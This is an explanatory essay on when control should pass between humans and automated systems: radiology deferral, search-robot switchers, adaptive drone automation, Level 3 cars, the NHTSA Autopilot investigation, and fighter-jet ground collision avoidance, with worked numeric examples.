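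Mozannar and Sontag mention early work on deferral in reinforcement learning, where software learns from the results of sequences of actions. This setting resembles robot control more closely than diagnosis does. A robot's designer would have to compare the likely outcomes of the whole stretch of driving after a handover, including the time the operator needs to understand the scene.

### Trust when clinicians can overrule the route

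Radiologists' trust in the machine might affect outcomes in a clinic, even though CoDoC doesn't use trust to route cases. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that the machine's verdict stood whenever CoDoC chose it. A radiologist who can reopen those cases has some control over whether it stands, and the liver-scan paper warns that senior radiologists may put their own judgement first.

Suppose the machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right, and the radiologist reverses 60 of its verdicts. If 40 of those verdicts were wrong, the number of correct decisions rises to 970. If only 20 were wrong, it falls to 930. When all errors are equally harmful, her reversals help only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses. Her general level of trust affects how many verdicts she reverses, but whether the reversals help depends on which verdicts she picks.

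The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, recalling a woman whom the machine has cleared is worthwhile as long as more than one in 51 such women has cancer. A radiologist needs much stronger grounds to reverse a machine's decision to recall. One workflow in the review of screening strategies follows this pattern, with clinics recalling women in the top 1% of AI risk unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive.

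CoDoC defers cases to a clinician when the AI's score is a poor guide, so trusting the AI too much can do harm on these cases. A radiologist who looks up the AI's opinion and follows it gives the case the answer that deferral was meant to avoid relying on. If she would be right about 85% of these cases alone and the AI about 70%, adopting its answer in a random half of them lowers her accuracy to 77.5%. Dvijotham and colleagues had the clinicians work without AI, which prevents this. They also acknowledge that many clinics use AI as an adviser, that trust and workload then affect how well the clinician and AI perform together, and that advice can bias clinicians without their noticing.

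## Search robots and drones that switch control on performance or workload

Even when a robot's designer can't compare both drivers on the same stretch of ground, software can watch how the current driver is doing and change drivers when progress is poor. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, describe a switcher that does this for search-and-rescue robots. (Manolis Chiou also led the study of operators' locus of control.)

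The 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was one of their reasons for building it. Workers there drove robots for many hours at a time, in hazmat suits and after only brief training. The robots had some autonomous functions, but the workers drove them entirely by hand because they didn't trust those functions. A trust gate would also have kept the robots under manual control. That may have been right, since navigation software copes badly with rubble, but the workers' distrust alone couldn't show whether the software would have driven worse than a tired novice.

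### Comparing progress with an expert

The Birmingham robot has the same two modes as the one in the locus-of-control study: manual steering, here with a joypad, and driving itself to a destination that the operator picks. In both modes, the switcher runs a route planner in the background as an "expert". The expert has a map of the building but ignores unexpected obstacles and sensor noise, so its speed towards the destination is an ideal. The switcher compares this with the robot's actual speed and smooths the difference over time:

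$$E_t = \alpha\,(s_E - s_R) + (1-\alpha)\,E_{t-1}$$

Here $s_E$ is the expert's speed, $s_R$ is the robot's, and $\alpha$ is 0.06, so a single new reading has little effect. The robot's limited acceleration caps the difference at 0.1 metres per second. If a robot that was on schedule stops abruptly, the smoothed error $E$ passes 0.07 after 20 updates. The formula resembles the one that produced a "trust" value for the haptic teleoperation system, but the result is not called trust here.

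Chiou and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the error level that triggers a switch by replaying recordings from an earlier experiment in which operators did all the switching. They kept the settings that best reproduced the operators' timing. The switcher was therefore tuned to switch when people tend to, which isn't necessarily when a switch helps. The same researchers had found that operators also switch because they prefer one mode, perhaps because they like being in control.

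The first version switched control whenever the error passed 0.07. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that this version switched far too often in a pilot test. The replacement version uses fuzzy logic, which lets an error count as partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches control when the error is more large than medium, unless the robot is reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight spot. With the published settings, the threshold is about 0.074, so the fuzzy logic hardly moved it. The rule about reversing may have made more difference.

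The switcher can only decide whether to change drivers. It transfers control when the current driver, whether operator or robot, is making poor progress. It does not estimate how well the new driver would do, so it measures one side of the inequality in the expected-loss benchmark and assumes the other. Chiou and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever receives control can correct the problem.

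### A simulated search

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a small arena and back. In one part of the arena, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes on ten cards were identical. Each participant did one run in which only the machine could switch modes and one in which either the machine or the operator could. The researchers compared these with runs the same people had done seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch.

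| | Operator switches | Both can switch | Machine switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time spent on the cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Runs in which both the operator and the machine could switch control were about 11% faster than those in which only the operator could, and participants found them easier. But the machine made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and it made none for four participants. Its switches would have to save an average of 34 seconds each to account for the whole 44-second gain.

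Practice is a more likely explanation for part of the gain, since everyone had done the operator-only runs first. The switcher may also have helped without taking control. Most participants said they trusted it to take over if necessary, so they may have felt free to neglect the robot and concentrate on the cards.

Runs in which both the operator and the machine could switch control were 18 seconds faster than runs in which only the machine could. The researchers varied the order of these two kinds of run, so the seven-month gap can't explain the difference. Operators' own judgement probably contributed something, although they rated the runs as slightly easier when only the machine could switch.

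The arena also suited the switcher in a way that a real search might not. The laser noise that disrupted the robot's sensors never coincided with the cards that occupied the operator, so the robot and the operator were never impaired at the same time. The researchers also told participants to prioritize the cards over the driving. Under these conditions, a switcher that simply changed drivers at any sign of trouble would usually be right, because the other driver was nearly always the better one.

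*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) tests the practice explanation in an experiment with the same design as the locus-of-control study, and the two papers may describe the same runs. Each person did five runs, and the machine could switch modes in only one of the two groups. The groups' completion times didn't differ significantly in the first run or the last. Both groups got faster, but after about an hour and a quarter they were still slower than an experienced operator. The paper concludes that the two kinds of switching perform equally well in pure navigation, and that practice partly explains the earlier advantage.

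"Equally well" is a little strong. With ten people in each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 1.3 standard deviations. Still, the result makes it unsafe to credit the full 44 seconds to the switcher. The paper also reports that by the fifth run, the group with the switcher did better on the shapes than when they had done the shapes alone, while the other group did not. It interprets this as a sign that people learned to rely on the switcher, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly when compared directly.

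### Conflicts over a real robot

Twelve people then drove a real robot through part of a university building to search for victims. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After leaving each search area, the operator had to mark the victim, any hazard sign and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

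Operators who could switch modes finished in 328 seconds on average, compared with 366 when they had to steer throughout. Runs in which the machine could also switch took 350 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from either. The faster times with operator switching fit the team's earlier simulation, in which it could beat both manual driving and autonomy. However, the team didn't test full autonomy on the real robot.

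Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts between the operators and the switcher over who should drive. Some operators moved closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past the box. The switcher was still measuring progress towards the centre of the room, so it treated both as failures and gave control to the robot. Operators who hadn't finished took control back.

The number of switches fits this account. There were 9.1 per run when only the operator could switch and 15.1 when both operator and machine could. The machine made 3.4 of the 15.1, so operators made 11.7, or 2.6 more than when only they could switch. Reversing three-quarters of the machine's switches would account for about that many extra. Runs with more machine switches also took longer ($r = .68$), but slow drivers trigger more switches, so this correlation doesn't show that the switching slowed anyone down.

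Many participants said they generally trusted the switcher but sometimes found it intrusive and felt unable to drive freely. A trust gate could have responded to that trust by switching more often, because an overall level of trust cannot represent their objections to particular takeovers. The expert's standard for good progress was also wrong, because the operator had changed the goal without informing the system. Benk and Sokol raised the same problem about machines whose standard for success stays fixed while the person's changes.

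Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting where the operator wants to go, or letting either side refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre. Joypad input could also help. The error may be equally large when the robot has stopped because its operator is drawing on a floor plan and when she is edging it past a box, but she is touching the controls only in the second case. A rule that switched control only when the joypad was idle would have avoided interrupting most manoeuvres, though it would still interrupt an operator who stopped to read a sign.

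Machine-initiated switching is more clearly useful when the operator can't switch at all. If the radio link fails, a robot that can take control without permission may be able to drive back to base instead of staying where it is. The experiments didn't test this, so their average completion times may understate the value of machine-initiated switching.

### Help for a drone operator who misses changes

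Progress towards a destination is a poor measure for someone supervising several vehicles at once. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, instead used signs of overload in the operator's performance. In their simulated reconnaissance mission, one person had to identify targets seen by a drone, reroute a ground vehicle around obstacles, answer radio messages and notice when an icon moved on a map.

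People often miss such changes when they are focused on something else. In an earlier study that Parasuraman and colleagues describe, people detected 79% of changes in an icon's position, but only 37% when there was a distraction such as a window closing. Missed changes can therefore indicate that an operator has lost track of the situation, though they don't measure workload directly.

The software tracked each operator's accuracy in the map task and turned on automatic target recognition for the drone when accuracy fell below a threshold. The researchers compared this adaptive help with no help and with target recognition that stayed on throughout. Both kinds of help improved change detection and situation awareness and lowered workload. Adaptive help improved change detection and lowered workload significantly more than constant help did.

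Operators with adaptive help did better than those with constant help, so they can't have improved by receiving more of it. But the result doesn't prove that the help came at the right times. Switching it on and off might keep people alert whenever it happens, or operators might benefit from identifying some targets themselves. A yoked control could separate these effects by giving each operator help at the moments when another operator's errors triggered it. Both operators would receive the same amount of help and the same number of switches, but the timing for the yoked operator would not depend on their own errors.

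The map score triggered the help, so its improvement isn't surprising. The lower workload is better evidence that the operators benefited more generally.

The software also took over a different task from the one in which it detected the problem. It handled target identification, which presumably left the operator more attention for the map. This fits the advice in *What to Automate* to choose automation that supports the particular mental resources a task overloads. A tunnel robot could likewise answer a routine status request while its operator steers.

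### When an overloaded operator should keep control

Some designers would use the operator's workload to decide when to shift control. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) describes a feedback loop in which a robot adjusts its help to keep the operator's workload moderate. Shifting work to a robot reliably reduces what the operator has to do, but it improves the result only if the robot does that work well enough. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* states that a machine must be able to do the work before anyone can delegate it, and that people must be willing to delegate.

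The tunnel robot example shows what a workload trigger misses. All the figures are invented, and those for an operator who is not overloaded come from the earlier example. As before, an error does the same harm whether the operator or the robot makes it.

| | Operator succeeds | Robot succeeds | Better driver | Workload trigger chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry tunnel, operator free | 90% | 95% | Robot | Operator |
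| Dry tunnel, operator overloaded | 75% | 95% | Robot | Robot |
| Wet tunnel, operator free | 85% | 60% | Operator | Operator |
| Wet tunnel, operator overloaded | 70% | 60% | Operator | Robot |

In the wet tunnel, the overloaded operator steers worse than usual but still better than a robot with scattered laser readings. Taking the steering away from her lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%. If she keeps steering and the software or a colleague deals with whatever is distracting her, the chance rises to 85%. The Birmingham simulations deliberately excluded cases where the operator and the robot were both impaired.

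A switcher based on progress might pass control back and forth here without identifying the better driver, because both would fall behind the expert's ideal speed. It could avoid this by keeping a record of how each driver had recently performed in similar conditions, but it would then be estimating comparative competence.

The opposite error occurs in the dry tunnel, where a relaxed operator keeps control of the steering although the robot would do slightly better. This may be justified, because an operator with nothing to do can lose track of the robot and be slow to help when it fails. A designer who wants to keep her involved should weigh that future benefit against the immediate loss of five percentage points.

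Fatigue needs a different response from distraction because it lasts longer. An operator distracted by a radio call may recover within a minute, but a tired one will still be tired when the robot gives the steering back. For the operator eleven hours into her shift, switching to the robot in the wet tunnel raised the chance of success only from 55% to 60%. Handing over to a rested colleague would raise it to 85%, provided the robot stops first so that the colleague has time to work out where the robot is.

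## Automated cars that limit autonomy by driving conditions

A search robot's switcher transfers control between human and machine only after progress has slowed, which may be too late on a motorway. Some carmakers instead decide in advance where a car may drive itself. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed it for, such as road type, speed, weather and traffic.

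The usual definitions come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the car's mistakes. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, including watching for hazards. The person in the driver's seat, whom J3016 calls the fallback-ready user, can do something else but has to take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car doesn't need a fallback-ready user, because it can reach a safe stop by itself.

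The standard also makes the driver responsible at Level 2 for judging whether conditions are suitable for using the automation. A Level 3 system has to check the conditions itself, allow activation only inside its domain, and request a takeover before leaving it.

The domain lists the situations in which the carmaker considers the machine's chance of error ($p_M$ in the expected-loss benchmark) low enough. It is a yes-or-no version of situational reliability and does not depend on the driver's trust.

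### The limits of Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system for the S-Class and the electric EQS. Germany's motor transport authority first approved it for speeds up to 60 km/h, as DW reported in *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*, and later raised the limit. The main conditions below come from Mercedes-Benz's American manual, *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), and its announcement of the newer German version, *Approved* (2024). The German weather and traffic limits come from electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026).

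| | United States | Germany, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Approved divided highways with at least two lanes | Autobahn |
| Top speed | 40 mph (65 km/h) | 95 km/h (59 mph) |
| Weather and light | Daylight, no rain or snow, not too cold | Good weather |
| Traffic | Heavy, with a vehicle ahead at a suitable distance | A vehicle ahead |

The American manual adds many smaller conditions. The system may be unavailable near roadworks, tunnels, pedestrians or an emergency vehicle with its siren on. It also needs clean sensors, a working phone connection and enough washer fluid. A camera has to detect the driver's head and both eyes, so very dark sunglasses can prevent activation.

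If a condition fails before activation, the driver can't switch the system on. If one fails during a drive, the car uses lights, sound and vibration to prompt her to take over. For limits that are predictable from the map, such as a tunnel, the display shows the remaining distance in advance. Her instructions in the manual are to respond immediately, but the car keeps driving while it waits. According to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan*, if she hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car slows to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, then unlocks the doors and calls the emergency services.

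In ten seconds, a car travels about 180 metres at 40 mph and 264 metres at 95 km/h, and the automation has to handle everything that happens in that distance. Georges Massing of Mercedes told Autonomous Vehicle International that nobody can expect a disengaged driver to notice an urgent danger and take over at once, so the car has to make emergency manoeuvres itself.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3

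By late 2026, neither Mercedes nor BMW offered Level 3 on the latest versions of the cars that had introduced it. Mercedes left Drive Pilot off the S-Class it released in January and the revised EQS. In November its chief technology officer said the company planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which he does not expect in mass production until after 2030, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has also left Level 3 off its updated 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues.

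Narrow conditions were a large part of the problem. A gate that requires every condition at once soon becomes restrictive. If each of ten conditions holds 90% of the time and they are independent, all ten hold only

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

of the time. Real conditions overlap, since rain affects both the weather limit and the sensors, so the loss would usually be smaller. But American customers paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, according to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Jacobs also mentions high costs and the loss of the supplier of the car's lidar, a laser sensor. The withdrawal therefore says little about how safely the gate assigned control.

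Mercedes is promoting a Level 2 system instead, which works in cities as well as on highways but requires the driver to supervise throughout. Drivers get help in far more places, but they can no longer do something else while the car drives, as they could with Drive Pilot. Tesla's Autopilot, also a Level 2 system, shows what can go wrong when drivers don't supervise.

### The Autopilot investigation

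Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working.

The investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the case. They set aside 489, for example because there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

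| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, obstacle or person in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for at least ten in 19. Across 135 incidents with data on drivers' responses, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

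The drivers who crashed had met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time, so the car's check was too weak to establish that anyone was supervising. These figures don't show how attentive Autopilot drivers are in general, because drivers who brake in time usually avoid crashing and so don't appear in the data.

The accidental disengagements happened when enough force on the wheel switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on. Investigators examined 55 crashes of this type in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. The drivers may not have realised that they needed to start steering. Other makers' systems paused their lane-keeping when the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

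NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it may lead drivers to trust the car too much. The agency concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that took much of the control and was easy to switch on.

### Crash counts and crash rates

These counts are not crash rates, which divide the number of crashes by the distance driven. NHTSA also found gaps in the data for Autopilot. Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States set off an airbag.

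If someone compared Autopilot's airbag crashes per mile with all other cars' police-reported crashes per mile, Autopilot could look more than five times as safe even if the true rates were identical. A fair comparison would need to count the same kinds of crashes, on similar roads and in similar weather. Comparing Tesla's count with other makers' counts can instead make Tesla look worse than it is, because most of them relied on customers to report crashes and so probably heard about fewer. NHTSA based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, especially how many an attentive driver could have avoided.

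The distinction still matters for *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), a more recent news report that describes further federal records of deaths. (FSD is Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance system.) The records add to the count, but they don't establish that the system caused the crashes or that fatal crashes have become more common per mile.

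### The recall and its remedy

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings and measures to reduce confusion about whether Autosteer was on. The update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise Autosteer could eventually lose access to it.

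Suspending inattentive drivers is almost the reverse of trust gating, which could give more autonomy to a driver who never intervened because she was looking at her phone. But the car can suspend her only if it detects her inattention, and drivers had passed Tesla's earlier checks while failing to respond to hazards.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The opening document, a second *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2024), identifies 20 crashes in cars with the update, all of the same three types. It adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

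The 20 crashes in about four and a half months show that the remedy didn't eliminate the problem. They amount to between four and five a month, compared with about 18 a month for the same three types of crash in the last year or so of the original analysis. The difference doesn't show how much the remedy helped, because many cars had the update for only part of the period, some reports may not have arrived yet, and neither figure accounts for miles driven.

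NHTSA tested Tesla's Autopilot with a camera obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This suggests at least one part of the remedy did little under those conditions. Better monitoring might not solve the problem either. The engineer Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere.

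Tesla had installed the software remedy on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, by the January filing of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the remedy works.

### Refusing a driver who trusts the car

Limiting automation by driving conditions can stop people from relying on it where its makers never intended it to work. A driver going 60 mph in the rain can't activate Drive Pilot, even if she trusts it completely. If the system relied on her trust instead, it would let the car drive in those conditions.

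The 145 low-grip crashes suggest that limiting autonomy by driving conditions could be useful. NHTSA says some drivers used Autopilot in low-grip conditions outside Tesla's recommendations, which a gate could have enforced. The gate wouldn't have prevented all 145 crashes, because people also lose control on wet roads when they steer for themselves. The car would also need to detect the conditions early, because a sudden handover as the tyres began to slip would make things worse.

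Regulators can require an automated car to stay within the driving conditions it was designed for, but this is only effective if the car can detect when it has left them. A map can record where a tunnel starts, but the car has to infer from its sensors that fog is too thick or that water has made the road slippery. Fog may also degrade the cameras needed to detect it. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation into how well a Tesla system detects poor visibility and whether it alerts the driver.

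The boundaries are also coarse. BMW's Level 3 system didn't work in wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG, although nothing changes abruptly on a dry road when the temperature falls from 3.1°C to 2.9°C. Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h with a software update, without new hardware, while the American version kept its limit of 40 mph. These limits partly reflect what the maker has tested and what the authorities have approved, which is a good reason to respect them, but they don't mark the exact speed or temperature at which the driver becomes better than the car.

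A gate based only on conditions can't determine that speed because it doesn't include an estimate of $p_H$, the driver's chance of error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a clear day at 45 mph the car would make a serious error every 100,000 miles, an alert driver every 200,000 and a drowsy driver every 20,000. If all these errors do equal harm, preventing the car from driving itself above 40 mph lowers the risk when the driver is alert but raises it when the driver is drowsy. A designer could still reasonably keep the limit, since drowsiness is hard to measure and a drowsy driver would also be poor at taking over from the car.

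Failures can also occur inside the domain. The American manual warns that Drive Pilot can't prevent every collision and that, in rare cases, it may not react to contact from another road user or prompt the user to take over. It tells the user to take control if she notices a serious fault, which could be difficult if she is watching a film on the central display.

The Autopilot crashes also show why takeover requests work poorly for sudden hazards. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard ten seconds before impact in only 17% of the frontal crashes with timing data. A Level 3 car facing similar hazards couldn't give ten seconds' notice in the other 83% unless its sensors detected the hazard sooner than a person could. Drive Pilot avoids many of these situations because it operates only at low speed and behind another vehicle, but the car has to handle the rest itself.

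### Willingness to delegate and readiness to drive

When the car requests a takeover, it can't infer from the driver's trust whether she is able to respond. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a review of research on cars that can plan, converse and remember past exchanges, separates willingness to delegate from readiness to resume control. A driver who gladly delegates may be too absorbed in a film to take over, while one who distrusts the car may be watching the road closely enough to take over at once. In these examples, a system that based the car's autonomy on trust would give it more autonomy with the driver who is less able to take over.

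Predicting when someone will use automation is not enough either. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, studied 16 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Their model predicts that a driver uses the automation when at least one of these conditions holds:

$$T > \theta_T, \qquad R < \theta_R, \qquad W > \theta_W$$

Here $T$ is trust, $R$ is perceived risk and $W$ is mental workload, and the thresholds differ between people. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for changes in use for most participants. Workload mattered for only one participant, probably because nobody had a second task.

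The model has no term for how well the person would drive after taking over. Participants were also told to pay attention and be ready to intervene, which is closer to Level 2 supervision than to what Drive Pilot allows. The simulated automation never failed, so the experiment can't show whether people would return to manual driving when the car needed help.

Feng divides readiness further into looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car. These recover at different speeds, so a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver has understood why the car is returning control to her. A stored preference for assertive driving doesn't show whether she is paying attention now.

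A car that talks to its driver also changes the behaviour it uses to assess whether she is ready to drive. In Feng's example, a car approaching unfamiliar roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and says, "I'm ready." She may have understood the scene or just be complying, and her answer might reflect confidence in the car more than her ability to drive it.

Suppose that 80% of drivers who understand the roadworks look at the blocked lane without a prompt, compared with 20% of those who don't. If the two groups are equally common, a glance at the lane raises the probability that a driver understands from 50% to 80%. If the car tells drivers to look there, and 95% of the first group and 85% of the second do so, the same glance raises the probability only to 53%, even if the eye tracker is perfectly accurate. These numbers are invented, but the effect resembles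 the circular inference in trust gating, where the software's own actions weaken its evidence.

Feng notes that refitting an existing model to the new behaviour could be enough if the model already records the prompt. Otherwise, designers would have to add the history of the exchange to the model and test it with both new ways of prompting and new drivers. They would also need to know what determined when the car prompted drivers. If it mostly prompted responsive drivers on easy roads, prompting would appear to improve takeovers even if it had no effect.

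The car can get better evidence by asking a harder question, such as which lane is open, because that is harder to answer without looking at the road and understanding it. But the question takes time and attention away from the takeover. If the exchange lasts four seconds, a driver with ten seconds has six left. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes, and that the car has to drive safely while it waits. If the roadworks are on the map, the car could ask a minute earlier, while it can still slow down or leave the motorway if the driver gives the wrong answer.

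## Fighter aircraft that take control before a crash

A Level 3 car can give its driver ten seconds to respond, but a fighter pilot diving towards a hillside may have two seconds left and may be unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft clear and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began retrofitting it to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

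The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, focused on a target, or unconscious because a hard turn has reduced blood flow to the brain. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, cites Air Force statistics in which such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

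### Waiting until the pilot should have acted

The software combines navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, it does this 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground.

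The 1.5-second margin came from flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and then rated their anxiety. Their ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this margin the nuisance budget. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the margin begins, so she shouldn't feel that the system has interfered.

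Earlier attempts to define a nuisance used height above the ground, which works badly because the height a pilot needs depends on how she is flying. Ignoring the roll and any change of speed, the height at which the system should act is roughly

$$h = \frac{v^2}{4g}(1-\cos\gamma) + 1.5\,v\sin\gamma$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost in the pull-up, and the second is the height lost in 1.5 seconds of diving. At 200 metres per second, $h$ is about 290 metres in a 30-degree dive and 770 metres in a 60-degree dive. A fixed limit of 770 metres would suit the steep dive, but in the shallow one it would take control more than six seconds before the last chance to recover.

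Waiting also gives the software better evidence that a pilot who hasn't pulled up is unable to. Suppose that the pilot is incapacitated in one dive in 1,000. If the software took over when 20% of able pilots had not yet pulled up, only about 0.5% of the pilots it took over from would be incapacitated. If it waited until only 0.1% of able pilots had not pulled up, about half would be. OPTIMo, the trust estimator from the drone experiments, treats a few seconds without an intervention as evidence of trust, but here the same inaction suggests that the pilot can't act.

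Waiting leads to slightly more crashes if a late recovery is less reliable than an early one. Suppose acting early saved 99.5% of incapacitated pilots and acting late saved 98%. Acting early would then prevent 15 more crashes per million dives and cause about 199,000 more needless pull-ups. On the expected-loss benchmark, acting early would be better only if a crash were more than 13,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up. A life and a fighter jet might well be worth that many spoiled practice attacks. But this comparison assumes that pilots leave the system on however often it interrupts them.

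### Design priorities and the override

Lyons and colleagues list three design principles for a collision avoidance system, in order of priority: it must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks recovering the aircraft below preventing nuisance warnings.

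Pilots can switch the system off, and Lockheed Martin says they can also override it. A test pilot told Fighter Sweep that unnecessary pull-ups were "easily paddled off".

Letting pilots override the system protects them from false activations but can ruin a genuine recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says an earlier test team let pilots override the system at all times because they insisted on having final authority. Extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed the team's mind. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the tests, said that even a slight override in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through the minimum safe height. Disoriented pilots most need the recovery, but they are especially likely to push the wrong way and may be the least able to judge whether to stop it.

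Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, describes a companion function that lets the pilot start a recovery manually. A pilot who realises she is disoriented can hand over control before the automatic system needs to act. Her choice is explicit, so the software doesn't have to infer it from her behaviour.

### Counting the pilots saved

Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by automatic ground collision avoidance vary with the source and the aircraft included. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from the laboratory's earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter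 jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed officially credited the system with only one F-22 save.

Calling an automatic recovery a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two incidents over a Nevada range in which pilots lost consciousness, came round during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. They might conceivably have woken in time without the pull-up. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who did so in December 2025. His F-16V, which had no Auto-GCAS, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him. But Auto-GCAS acts so late that few unconscious pilots would recover unaided after that point.

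The count doesn't show how many aircraft crashed with the system on, or how often it pulled up needlessly. The often-quoted 98% is a design figure for the share of past accidents that the system should have been able to prevent. Crashes of unprotected aircraft can't all be blamed on the missing system. After another Taiwanese F-16V crashed in January 2026, a former instructor warned against doing so in NOWnews, because Auto-GCAS depends on the mission computer and couldn't have worked if that computer had failed.

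### The argument from acceptance

A pilot's trust does not affect when the system takes control, but it may still determine whether the system can prevent a crash, because operators disable or work around machines they distrust. This is the strongest practical argument for taking trust seriously.

Suppose one version of Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it is on, and pilots leave it on for 95% of flights. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, it prevents about 93% of them overall. A second version acts earlier and prevents 99.5% of crashes while it is on, but it interrupts pilots so often that they switch it off on 30% of flights, so it prevents only about 70% overall. That would explain why the designers gave avoiding nuisance a higher priority than avoiding collisions.

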